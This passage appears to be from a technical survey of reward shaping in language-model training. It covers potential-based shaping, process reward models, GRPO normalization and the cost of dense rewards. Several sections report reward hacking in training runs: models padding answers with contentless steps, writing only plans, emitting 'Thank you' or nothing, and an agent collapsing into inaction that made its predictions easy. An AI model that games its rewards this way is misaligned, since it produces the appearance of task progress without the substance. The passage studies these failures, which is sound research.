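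A weaker version is true. If some policy can answer every question correctly, every best policy under the new reward also does, because a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. Quality then only breaks ties between correct responses, as Zhang and colleagues intend.

Real models can't answer every question correctly, so quality can outweigh correctness. For example, a policy that is right 90% of the time, with an average quality of 0.5 on its correct answers, can earn less reward than one that is right 85% of the time with an average quality of 0.9 on its correct answers.

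| Policy | Correct | Quality | New expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.5 | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.810 |
| Second | 85% | 0.9 | 0.85 × 0.98 = 0.833 |

The second is now better. The same reversal could happen with an unlimited model if chance affects the result, as when an agent depends on an unreliable website. But the damage is limited, because a policy that is right a fraction p of the time earns between 0.8p and p. A policy that is right 90% of the time can therefore lose only to one that is right more than 72% of the time. This limit would not hold if a bonus were added to every response, right or wrong.

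The quality score improves accuracy, but part of the gain comes from the formula it is used in. A seven-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on correctness alone averaged 27.9% on science and general reasoning and 44.0% on mathematics. Adding the quality score raised these averages to 31.1% and 46.0%, and using an existing process reward model in the same formula raised them to 30.1% and 44.5%. Since v is 0 for wrong answers, neither scorer helps when every attempt in a group fails.

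### A theorem for a final result marked by rubric

*HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) gives the clearest guarantee for the bus-report setting. A harness is the program around a language model that decides what the model does next. The harness in this paper chooses among seven operations: observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise and submit. The language model doesn't change. At the end, the result receives a mark G based on a rubric.

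Let H be the maximum number of steps, and let Φₜ be a potential that may differ from one step number to the next. Yi and Song add Φₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ) at each step and require Φ_H to be 0. The expected total then becomes

expected G − expected Φ₀(s₀)

The best policy therefore stays the same, because the intermediate potentials cancel as usual when γ = 1. The condition Φ_H = 0 applies only at step H, so if an agent submits on step 12 of a possible 40, the code must also set the potential to 0 on submission.

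Yi and Song also state that rewarding a particular kind of action can change the best policy. The bus report is a simple example. Its draft would get a mark of 0.725 because it doesn't compare the city with another. The agent has time for one more operation before it submits. Revising would add a true comparison and raise the mark to 0.875, while checking would find no errors and leave it at 0.725. If the developer wants careful agents, they might add a bonus of 0.2 for every check.

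| Operation before submission | Final mark | With a bonus for checking | With the 0.2 as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Check | 0.725 | 0.925 | 0.725 |

With the bonus, the agent does better by checking a report that needs revision than by revising it. Any bonus above 0.15 has this effect. In the last column, the state after a check has a potential of 0.2, which the agent loses when it submits, so revising is again the best choice.

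The experiments don't test the theorem, because Yi and Song set every potential to 0 and train only on final marks. Shaping could not have helped their training method, which gives every step of a stored attempt the same weight, based on how far the attempt's total reward is above the average for the same task. Valid shaping subtracts the same number from every total for that task, so no weight would change. To benefit from the potentials, the method would have to give different steps different credit.

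The learned harness improved average scores by 18.2 percentage points on an adapted set of customer-service tasks and by 10.0 points on coding. Each test used 20 new tasks, with nine attempts per task. The same scoring procedure produced both the training rewards and the test results, so some of the improvement may be specific to that procedure.

### How the systems compare

In the table, "guarantee" means an assurance that the added reward leaves the best policy for the original task unchanged.

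| System | What it scores | What happens at the end | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TRCA* | Evidence, execution and invalid actions, by fixed rules | The agent keeps its rewards, including those for repeated steps | None |
| Step-wise rubric rewards, Xie and colleagues | Each step of a written solution, by an LLM judge | The agent keeps its rubric credit | None |
| ARCO, Tian and colleagues | Each search or answer, by a rubric model that learns during training | The last score should bring the total to 1 or 0 | Only if the scores add up exactly |
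| TACO, Feng and colleagues | Answers before and after tool use, by an answer checker | The agent keeps the improvement | None for the full method |
| PGPO, Zheng and colleagues | Observations, by the average return of attempts that reached them | The last potential is subtracted from the final reward | None, because training doesn't use the totals |
| Thinking rewards, Zhang and colleagues | A finished chain of reasoning, by a reward model | The score changes the reward for correct answers | Best policies stay correct if a policy can always be correct |
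| HarnessMDP, Yi and Song | The final result, by rubric, with any potential along the way | The potential is 0 | Proved, but the experiments use no shaping |

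## An audit of stored reasoning: how often step rewards favour a wrong answer

If step rewards don't cancel out, a wrong answer can receive more reward than a right one. With many stored attempts and a score for every step, researchers can check how often this happens without training a model. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) reports this check for about 84,000 attempts at multiple-choice questions. The paper tests the plain sum of the step scores, an earlier remedy called Delta, and two remedies it proposes.

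### Reward for needless steps

The problem first appeared when Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and a process reward model added a score between 0 and 1 for every step. Since the scores were never negative, extra steps could raise the total but never lower it, and six needless steps could earn more than a correct answer.

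The model learned to write such steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern" (which scored 0.98) and "Solve" (0.93) without working anything out, then went on adding steps of a word or less. The step "nothing" scored 0.13, and the total was 146.42. The high scores may come from how Gao and colleagues trained the process reward model, which was to label a step correct if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. A needless step rarely prevents that.

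Two common remedies, a fixed penalty per step and dividing the scores by the number of steps, could still give a padded solution a higher total than the original. Gao and colleagues proposed two others. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with 0. If η is 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and one that scores 0.6 earns −0.3, so padding can't raise the total. Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step earns only the reward for the answer. For a solution with K steps and scores r₁, r₂, …, the additions are

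(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_K₋₂ − r_K₋₁) + r_K₋₁ = r₁

The scores of later steps no longer affect the total, but the first step's score still does, as with any potential that depends on the action (here Φ(s, a) is minus the step's score). A first step that scores 0.9 adds 0.5 more to the total than one that scores 0.4, which outweighs a drop of up to 10 percentage points in the chance of earning the reward of 5 for a correct answer.

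Something similar happens at later steps. The reward for step 3 is r₃ − r₄, so the model loses r₄ before it is credited with step 4. Training methods such as PPO credit an action only with the rewards that follow it. Gao and colleagues prove that, from step 4 onwards, these rewards add up to r₄ plus the reward for the answer. Delta therefore removes the incentive to add steps but still encourages the model to make each step score highly.

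| Reward during training | Accuracy on the MATH test |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers and Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The 11.2% is from the first of five passes through the training problems, and accuracy fell further after that. Clip and Delta prevented this collapse but added little to training on correct answers alone. The combination raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points in five of six models and lowered it by 0.4 points in the sixth.

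### The lowest score instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that summing step scores is the problem, because one false step can ruin a solution however many good steps surround it. They use the lowest step score as the value of the whole solution. They give every step up to and including the worst one that score, and later steps 0.

When a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model was trained on summed step scores, its training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80 it averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Training on the lowest step score instead, without checking final answers, raised the average to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on answer checks alone. Combining step scores with answer checks on a tenth of the problems gave 53.3%. Most of the combination's lead over answer checks alone came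 from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and answer checks alone scored 60.0%. All figures for trained models come from the best saved version of each.

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their models exploited the scores:

- **Thinking without solving.** Steps that planned a solution scored higher than steps that carried it out. With summed scores, the model learned to write only the plan.
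- **A single enormous step.** This came from a faulty comparison between attempts, which subtracted an average score at every step and so penalized solutions with more steps.
- **No solution at all.** The model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores without knowing that nothing would follow.

When step scores were the only reward, the empty responses still appeared at about training step 270, even when the lowest step score was used. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems kept training stable. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, 2026) also reports that training directly on combined step scores raised those scores while measured answer correctness stayed flat.

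Using the lowest step score limits the reward from padding, but it doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Suppose each step scores 1 or −1 and a correct answer adds 1. A correct solution with one step wrongly marked as bad then totals 1 − 1 = 0, while a wrong solution with every step marked as good totals 0 + 1 = 1.

### The stored attempts

The audit used data that Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built in *VersaPRM* to train a process reward model for subjects beyond mathematics. An eight-billion-parameter model wrote up to 16 solutions to each of 5,750 questions in fields from law to physics. A larger model, given the right answer, then looked for the first step in each solution that was wrong, hard to verify or off topic. Zeng and colleagues gave that step −1 and every step before it +1, and discarded everything after it. Steps that only repeated earlier information also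 got +1.

These labels reward longer attempts. Suppose one attempt reaches the right answer in two good steps, and another makes five good steps and then a mistake that leads to a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1, the right attempt totals 2 + 1 = 3 and the wrong one totals 5 − 1 = 4.

Zeng and colleagues checked 90 attempts by hand and estimated that about 75% of all attempts were labelled correctly. A judge used in training may be much less accurate, because it usually isn't given the answer. When they removed both the answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the judge's instructions, its agreement with the human check fell from 83% to 7% on attempts originally labelled error-free.

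### What the audit found

For each question, Forbes and colleagues added each attempt's step labels to its answer reward and looked for the attempt with the highest total. If the added rewards preserved the best policies, every right answer would share the highest total and no wrong answer would reach it. The results fall into four categories.

| | Highest total for its question | Lower total |
|---|---|---|
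| Right answer | True positive | False negative |
| Wrong answer | False positive | True negative |

The results below are percentages of all attempts. GRM and ADOPS are the two remedies that Forbes and colleagues adapted from their earlier work.

| Category | Sum of step labels | Delta | GRM | ADOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 3.2% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| False negatives | 44.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
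| True positives | 7.4% | 51.6% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| True negatives | 44.6% | 34.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |

That 44.8% of attempts are false negatives mainly shows that the step labels give different totals to right answers with the same base reward. A right answer counts as a false negative if any other answer to the question has a higher total, even another right one. There were about 14.6 attempts per question, so if every question had a single winner and that winner was always right, only 6.8% of attempts would be true positives. Since 52.2% of all attempts were right, the other 45.4% would still be false negatives, even though no wrong answer had won.

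The 3.2% is more worrying than it looks because only 10.6% of attempts had the highest total for their question, so about three in ten of those top-scoring attempts were wrong. Some of the wrong ones may come from questions that every attempt got wrong, where there was no correct attempt to score above. Forbes and colleagues don't report these cases separately.

Such questions may also explain much of Delta's 13.5%. With these labels, a wrong attempt totals at most 1 under Delta, while a right attempt with at least two steps and a good first step totals 2. A wrong attempt can therefore win only if the question has no right attempt of that kind. All wrong attempts with good first steps may then tie for the highest total, so one question can produce a dozen false positives. GRM gives these attempts a total of 0. They apparently don't count as winners, because the audit compares each attempt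 with the highest positive total. The table therefore doesn't show that Delta is more likely than the plain sum to put a wrong answer ahead of a right one.

The error rates also depend on how much a right answer is worth. If a right answer earned 5, as in Gao and colleagues' training, the right attempt in the example would beat the wrong one 7 to 4. However, the data leave out every step after the first bad one, and in real training a wrong attempt could keep collecting reward after its mistake.

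The audit trained no model, so it shows which stored attempts a reward would favour, but not whether a model would learn to produce more of them. The evidence for that comes from training runs such as those of Gao and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues.

### Subtracting the average

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) introduced generalized reward matching (GRM), which generalizes the paper's method of subtracting all the extra reward on the last step. In GRM, a schedule sets what share of each extra reward to subtract at each later step. The shares for each reward must add up to 1, and no share may be subtracted before the agent has received that reward.

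With discounting, a late penalty has to be larger to cancel an early reward. If γ is 0.99, cancelling a reward of 1 at the first step takes a penalty of about 23,000 at the thousandth. Forbes and colleagues blame these growing penalties for the last-step version never scoring a point on Montezuma's Revenge.

The version for language models avoids this by setting γ to 1 and subtracting the attempt's average step reward at every step. For step rewards F₁, …, F_N, the new reward for step t is

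F′ₜ = Fₜ − (F₁ + … + F_N) ÷ N

Adding these up gives the sum of the rewards minus N times their average, which is 0. In the example, the wrong attempt has an average of 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67, so its five good steps get 0.33 each and its bad step gets −1.67. The right attempt has an average of 1, so both its steps get 0. With the answer reward, the total is 0 for the wrong attempt and 1 for the right one. The zero error rates in the table therefore follow from arithmetic, so the audit could only confirm that the code was right.

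However, the step scores may no longer add any information for a training method that uses only an attempt's total. A method that credits each step with the rewards that follow it can still use the scores, but the guarantee then no longer covers individual choices. Because the average includes later steps, part of a reward is subtracted before the agent receives it, which the 2024 version did not allow.

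Suppose a model has written three good steps and must now give its answer. The judge would mark the right answer as bad and the wrong answer as good.

| Last step | Step labels | Average | Addition on the last step | Last step with answer reward | Whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The right answer scores higher over the whole attempt, but a method that counts only the rewards from the last step onwards would favour the wrong one.

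GRM itself does not need an answer key, but it can be calculated only after an attempt is complete, because the average depends on every step. Bahrpeyma also notes that GRM is restricted to tasks that end.

### Correcting only the scores that change the winner

Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), the less restrictive method that Forbes and colleagues tested on Montezuma's Revenge, corrects extra rewards only where they would change which action is best. The version for language models uses completed attempts instead of the agent's estimates and applies one of two rules at each step.

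If the attempt ends in a wrong answer, its step rewards from that point on may add up to at most

1 + (best total of step rewards among right attempts from the same point) − ε

where the 1 is the reward for a right answer and ε is a tiny number. Any excess is subtracted. If the attempt ends in a right answer and its step rewards add up to less than the best total, the method adds the difference. The best total counts as 0 if it would otherwise be negative.

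In the example, the right attempt needs no correction, because its step total of 2 is the best among right attempts. In the table, we apply the rule to the wrong attempt with ε = 0.01, starting from the last step because each total includes the corrected rewards that follow. After its first step, the wrong attempt has text that no right attempt shares, so we take the best right total from there as 0.

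| Step | Label | Total from here before correction | Limit | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | −1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 | 0.99 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.99 | 0.99 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.99 | 2.99 | 0 |

The wrong attempt now totals 1.99 instead of 4, and the right one still totals 3. If another right attempt had a step total of 1, the method would add 1, so both right attempts would total 3.

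Unlike GRM, ADOPS preserves some differences between wrong attempts, so it can still rank them. But it guarantees only that the best policy, which always gives a right answer, stays the best. Suppose that policy is out of reach and the choice is between two others. One is right 70% of the time, and its wrong attempts fail on the first step, for a total of −1. The other is right only 50% of the time, but its wrong attempts total 1.99, like the one in the table. The first has an expected total of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.8, and the second has 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.99, or about 2.5, so the less accurate policy scores higher. Under GRM, the expected totals would be 0.7 and 0.5.

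ADOPS also requires knowing whether each answer is right, which is possible for a multiple-choice question but not for a council report with a rubric score of 0.725. Forbes and colleagues also assume that the model's text completely determines the next state. This is true of written reasoning, but an agent could run the same web search twice and get different results.

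## What group-relative training does to a shaping reward

Like GRM, correct potential-based shaping adds the same number to the total of every attempt at a task, so it gives GRPO no training signal when whole attempts are compared. To benefit from the potential, a developer has to credit single turns separately or keep the final potential that the theorem requires removing. Four studies from 2026 show the possible benefits and drawbacks of such choices. None of them uses an LLM judge, and almost all their scores come from programs and answer checks, so a judge's mistakes cannot explain the results.

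### Why correct shaping cancels out

Suppose the agent writes the bus report four times, γ is 1, the prompt has a potential of 0.2, and every ending has a potential of 0. Shaping then subtracts 0.2 from every attempt's total, however far the agent got.

| Group of four attempts | Totals | Mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail, no shaping | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All fail, with shaping | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | −0.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
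| One passes, no shaping | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| One passes, with shaping | 0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.05 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

Shaping adds the same −0.2 to every total, so subtracting the group's mean removes it, and the standard deviation doesn't change. Every advantage, and therefore every update, is the same as it would have been without shaping. The best policy stays the same, but the agent still learns nothing from four failures.

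The cancellation also requires γ to match the discount applied to the rewards. GRPO usually adds up an attempt's rewards without discounting. If the developer computes the shaping reward as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with γ = 0.99, each intermediate state leaves −0.01Φ behind. An attempt that spends thirty turns at a potential of 0.6 loses 0.18, while one that spends them at 0.2 loses 0.06. If both fail, GRPO gives a higher advantage to the one that made less progress.

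### Crediting single turns

A developer can instead give each turn its own advantage, based on the rewards from that turn onwards. With correct shaping and a final reward of R, those rewards add up to R − Φ(s) for a turn taken in state s.

Subtracting a number that depends only on the state doesn't change the average update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short proof. The update for an action is its credit times ∇log π(a|s), the direction that makes the action more likely. The average contribution of Φ(s) is therefore

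Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) Φ(s) = Φ(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = Φ(s) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, so the contributions of Φ(s) to the update cancel on average. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) concludes that shaping therefore has no effect on the expected updates of such methods and can make them noisier.

Whether the noise rises or falls depends on the potential. Suppose 90% of the reports the agent submits from a full notes file succeed. If that state has a potential of 0.9, the average squared credit for submitting falls from 0.90 to 0.09, and the updates become less noisy. If only 10% of the reports succeed and the potential is still 0.9, the average squared credit rises from 0.10 to 0.73.

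Correct shaping therefore can't help an agent that never succeeds, even if each turn gets its own credit. R is always 0 for such an agent, so the average update is zero with or without the potential. A good potential can give agents that learn Q estimates a better starting point, but GRPO keeps no such estimates.

A third option is to credit each turn only with its own change in potential. *TRACE* (2026) builds on this but also looks several turns ahead and adds the usual GRPO advantage for the outcome. In the bus task, filling the notes file would earn +0.4 immediately, even in a group where every report fails.

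But the potential now has to be accurate. Suppose a full file has a potential of 0.6, but only 30% of the reports submitted from it succeed. Submitting earns 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 on average, while leaving the file unchanged earns 0, so the agent learns not to submit. If the credit included all later rewards, leaving the file unchanged would be worse than submitting, because the agent would lose the 0.6 when it ran out of steps.

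| What determines a turn's credit | When every attempt fails | Is the best policy preserved? |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt's total, final potential 0 | No signal | Yes |
| Rewards from that turn onwards, final potential 0 | No signal on average | Yes |
| Only that turn's change in potential | A signal | Only if the potential is accurate enough |
| The attempt's total, final potential kept | A signal | Not always |

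### Keeping the final potential

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, kept the final potential. They built 1,170 computer tasks for training agents, such as rebuilding a clean sales database from six months of messy shop records. For each task, a program generates the correct data, then damages a copy and gives it to the agent. Because the program still has the correct version, it can grade unfinished work after every turn.

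The reward for an attempt is

R = 1[pass] + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

where 1[pass] is 1 if the agent submits its work and a strict checker accepts it, and 0 otherwise.

To calculate Φ, the program divides the task into parts with weights that add up to 1 and gives each part a score between 0 and 1. It then lowers each part's score to the lowest score among that part and everything it depends on. The following example is simplified and uses made-up numbers.

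| Part of the database | Depends on | Weight | Own score | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Nothing | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Links between tables | Sales records | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Monthly totals | Both of the above | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The potential is 0.5. Without the rule about dependencies it would be 0.74, and the agent would get much of its credit for work built on faulty records. Hu and colleagues also tried 14 ways of gaming the score on each task and included the task only if all 14 scored 0.

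Every attempt that passes earns a higher reward than every attempt that fails. Φ is 1 exactly when the checker would accept the work, so a pass earns 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A failure earns at most 0.25, which the agent gets if it finishes everything but never submits. So if some policy can always pass, the best policies under the new reward are the ones that always pass.

The ranking of less reliable policies can change. Let p be the share of attempts that pass, and f the average final potential of those that fail. The expected reward is

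1.25p + 0.25(1 − p)f

Suppose one policy passes less often than another, so that p₁ < p₂. The comparison favors the first policy most if its failures end almost complete, with f close to 1, and the second policy's failures achieve nothing. The first then earns 1.25p₁ + 0.25(1 − p₁) = p₁ + 0.25, and the second earns 1.25p₂. The first can therefore win only if

p₂ − p₁ < 0.2 × (1 − p₁)

which means that the pass rates must differ by less than 0.2.

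| More reliable policy passes | Less reliable policy can win only if it passes more than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 87.5% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 20% | 0% |

The distortion is small for a policy that usually passes but can be severe on hard tasks. If one policy passes 10% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing, a policy that never passes scores higher if its average final potential is above 0.5. Training then no longer optimizes the original objective, though this may be acceptable early on, when an agent that gets halfway is arguably a better starting point.

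Hu and colleagues changed the objective deliberately, because a final potential of 0 would again give every failed attempt the same total. To show how much this matters, they ran eight attempts with an untrained 27-billion-parameter model and eight with the trained one on each of twelve versions of the database task. None of the 192 attempts passed, so a pass-or-fail reward would have given no signal in any of the 24 groups, but the final potentials differed within every group.

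They then trained a nine-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with different rewards and tested it on 18 other tasks, with five attempts at each.

| Training reward | Average score | Attempts that fully solve the task | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| Pass or fail only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| Pass or fail, plus changes in Φ | 0.29 | 7% | 11% |
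| Pass or fail, plus Φ itself on every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 6% |

The model trained on pass or fail alone did not improve, which supports giving partial credit. But the difference between 6% and 11% is one task out of 18, and all the runs used the same random seed. Rewarding the potential itself on every turn (last row) gave the same average score as rewarding differences in potential, which complicates the case for differences. However, it also led to more attempts running out of room before the agent submitted anything, as expected from a reward for staying in a good state.

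These runs also credited changes in Φ to the turns where they happened, so they don't show whether the final potential alone was enough. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *ProCredit*. Their agents carry out tasks in simulated apps, such as moving a wake-up alarm earlier and turning off all the others. A set of checks determines whether the agent succeeded. During training, the software reruns these checks after every turn and adds 0.5 times the change in the fraction passed to the reward.

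In one version, this progress affects only the attempt's total. In the other, the totals are the same, but each turn also gets credit for the progress from that turn onwards. The table shows the share of test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Success reward only | Progress in the total | Progress also credited to turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.3% | 65.4% | 71.5% |
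| 9 billion | 72.8% | 74.8% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 75.0% | 76.4% | 78.7% |

Adding progress to the total gave no consistent gain, while crediting it to turns helped at every size. On a harder set of tasks, with apps unseen in training, turn credit led the other progress version by 1.7 to 5.1 points. Keeping the final potential therefore seems less useful than showing the agent where it made progress. The change to the objective is also larger here, because the coefficient is 0.5 instead of 0.25. By the same derivation, a policy can win with a pass rate up to a third lower (0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33).

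These limits would be weaker if an LLM judge supplied the final potential. Suppose a reliable check decides whether a bus report passes, but the judge can give any report a potential between 0 and 1. A pass earns at least 1 and a failure at most 0.25, so a pass still outranks a failure. But a policy that passes 90% of the time with reports the judge scores 0 earns 0.90, while one that passes 70% of the time and always gets a potential of 1 earns 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.95. The policy with the higher reward can now have a pass rate up to 25 percentage points lower, even among reliable policies.

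Without a pass-or-fail check, shaping can also reverse the ranking of two individual reports. If the base reward is a rubric mark, a report with a mark of 0.80 and a final potential of 0.4 gets a total reward of 0.90, while one with a mark of 0.70 and a final potential of 0.9 gets 0.925.

### How a tiny reward becomes a large one

It might seem safe to keep a doubtful shaping reward as long as its coefficient is very small. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows why this fails in GRPO. If every attempt in a group fails, the only differences between the rewards come from the shaping term λs, where λ is the coefficient and s is the attempt's score. The standard deviation of these rewards is λ times the standard deviation of the scores, so

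Aᵢ = λ(sᵢ − mean of s) ÷ (λ × standard deviation of s) = (sᵢ − mean of s) ÷ standard deviation of s

and λ has disappeared. (This ignores ε, which is only 0.000001 in Wang's experiments.) The table compares groups in which a success is worth 10.

| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All fail | 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.09 | −1.18, −0.59, +0.29, +1.47 |
| All fail, coefficient a tenth as large | 0, 0.002, 0.005, 0.009 | −1.18, −0.59, +0.29, +1.47 |
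| One succeeds | 10, 0.02, 0.05, 0.09 | +1.73, −0.59, −0.58, −0.57 |

When one attempt in a group succeeds, the shaping reward has little effect. But when all of them fail, the failure with the highest shaping reward gets almost as large an advantage as a success would, and making the shaping coefficient smaller doesn't reduce that advantage. On hard tasks, where most groups contain only failures, the agent may therefore learn mainly from a reward that the developer thought negligible.

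Wang adds a qualification for training that also penalizes invalid actions. The advantages of failed attempts then depend on whichever varies more, the shaping reward or the penalties. The shaping coefficient matters only if the two vary by similar amounts, or if it is so small that the penalties determine the advantages instead.

### An agent that learned to be predictable

Wang tested this with a reward for accurate predictions. On each step of a household task in ALFWorld, the agent predicts what it will observe next, including where it will be and whether a container will be open. A program compares the prediction with what happens and scores its accuracy from 0 to 1. The shaping reward is 0.1 times the change in accuracy since the previous step. These rewards can add at most 0.1 to an attempt's total, or a hundredth of the reward for success.

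The theorem doesn't cover this reward because the potential depends on the agent's own predictions and the final potential is not 0. Still, adding at most 0.1 to the total looks harmless.

The training software, however, normalizes individual steps rather than totals. It calculates one mean and one standard deviation for all the steps in a group, up to 200 for four attempts of 50 steps. Suppose all four attempts fail, and in each one the accuracy rises from 0 to 1 on a single step and then stays there. The totals are all 0.1, so comparing whole attempts would give no signal. But among the 200 steps, four earn 0.1 and the rest earn 0, which gives those four an advantage of 7. The advantages that Wang measured in failed groups reached 5 to 9, whereas normalizing four totals could never produce an advantage above about 1.7.

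Judging each step by its own reward also undoes the subtraction that is supposed to make it safe to reward differences. A step with an accurate prediction gets credit for the rise in accuracy, and any later fall counts against a different step. The agent therefore gets the most reward on each step when its prediction comes true, which is easiest when nothing changes.

The study covers 74 training runs, mostly with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. All eleven runs that kept this reward and the ordinary division by the group's standard deviation collapsed, except in a synthetic puzzle environment where the agents almost never succeeded in the first place. In the main run, which used the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate reached 34.4% after 25 training steps, began to fall at about step 45 and was 0% at step 85. By the end, the agent's predictions were always right,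 and every attempt lasted until the step limit.

Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model next to a healthy one. The collapsed model visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for the healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. It also made fewer invalid actions (0.5% against 17.3%), so a developer who checked only for invalid actions would have preferred it.

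The main comparisons use the four-billion-parameter model. Each success rate is an average over the last six checks during training, with 32 attempts per check.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, coefficient 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, coefficient 0.03 | 0.0% |
| Prediction reward, coefficient 0.01 | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
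| No prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward, groups with only failures left out | 39.6% |
| Random scores with the same variance | 23.4% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, which is strong evidence for the explanation, since nothing else about the training changed. But even then, the agent did at least as well without the prediction reward. In a larger test on 140 tasks, the final models trained without the division scored 52.9% with the prediction reward and 57.9% without it.

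The random scores more than halved the success rate but did not drive it to zero. Magnified noise therefore does harm by itself, but complete collapse seems to require a score that the agent can raise. This control was a single run, like most of the others.

Wang took a collapsed agent after 125 training steps, removed the division and trained it for 50 more steps, but it still never succeeded. Its predictions were already perfect and all its attempts failed, so the rewards gave it almost no signal for improving.

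The problem is specific to dividing by a group's standard deviation. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares steps taken from the same state, keeps this division and also collapsed. Three methods without it did not collapse, including one that divides by the standard deviation of the whole training batch. The result also holds in WebShop, the simulated online shop, where the prediction reward lowered success from 60.4% to 1.0% and removing the division restored it to 59.4%.

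*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) also normalizes the rewards of all the turns in a group together, so rewards that are systematically larger at some turns stay larger. *TRACE* instead adds its turn credit without normalizing it across the group.

Magnifying a small reward is not always harmful. Ma and colleagues also divide the totals by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies differences in progress between failed attempts. Their agents still improved, probably because their score measures progress on the task itself. Hu and colleagues make the same argument for their potential, which they compute by comparing the agent's work with the correct data. Predictions are much less closely tied to success. When Wang instead trained the model directly to write the correct predictions, the success rate was 69.3%, compared with 76.0% when the predictions were shuffled so that they no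 longer matched their steps. A useful judge score could therefore do better than the prediction reward.

The same arithmetic applies to a judge's scores, however. Suppose four bus reports all fall short of the passing score of 0.7, and the developer adds a small multiple of the rubric score to the reward without setting the final potential to 0. Three of the reports score 0.50. The fourth is no better but invents a comparison with another city, which the judge accepts, so it scores 0.65. Its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as if it had been the only report to pass. Lowering the coefficient wouldn't change these advantages, because they are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without that division, the invented comparison would add only 0.15 times the coefficient to the report's reward, so a small coefficient would keep its effect small.

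### What the extra scores cost

A shaping reward that improves each update can still be a poor use of computing power. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested this in 1,668 training runs on six small models. In the main experiments, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They cut each solution in five places and had the model finish it four times from each cut. The share of correct endings estimated the model's chance of success from that point, and each segment of the solution got credit for the change in that chance. This "Monte-Carlo" reward is close to one based on the ideal potential, which would use the best policy's chance of success instead of the current model's.

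After the same number of updates, the model trained with this reward was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO. But the extra endings made up 91% of all generated tokens. Five cuts per solution, with four endings each, give twenty endings. If the cuts are evenly spaced, an ending is about half as long as a solution, so the twenty endings are about as long as ten solutions and make up 10/11, or 91%, of the tokens. With the same number of generated tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates and the Monte-Carlo version made 50.

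The table shows how far each version was ahead of or behind ordinary GRPO, in percentage points.

| Source of the step scores | Equal generated tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four endings per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Two endings per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One ending per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| A learned estimate of success, no extra endings | −0.4 | −1.2 |

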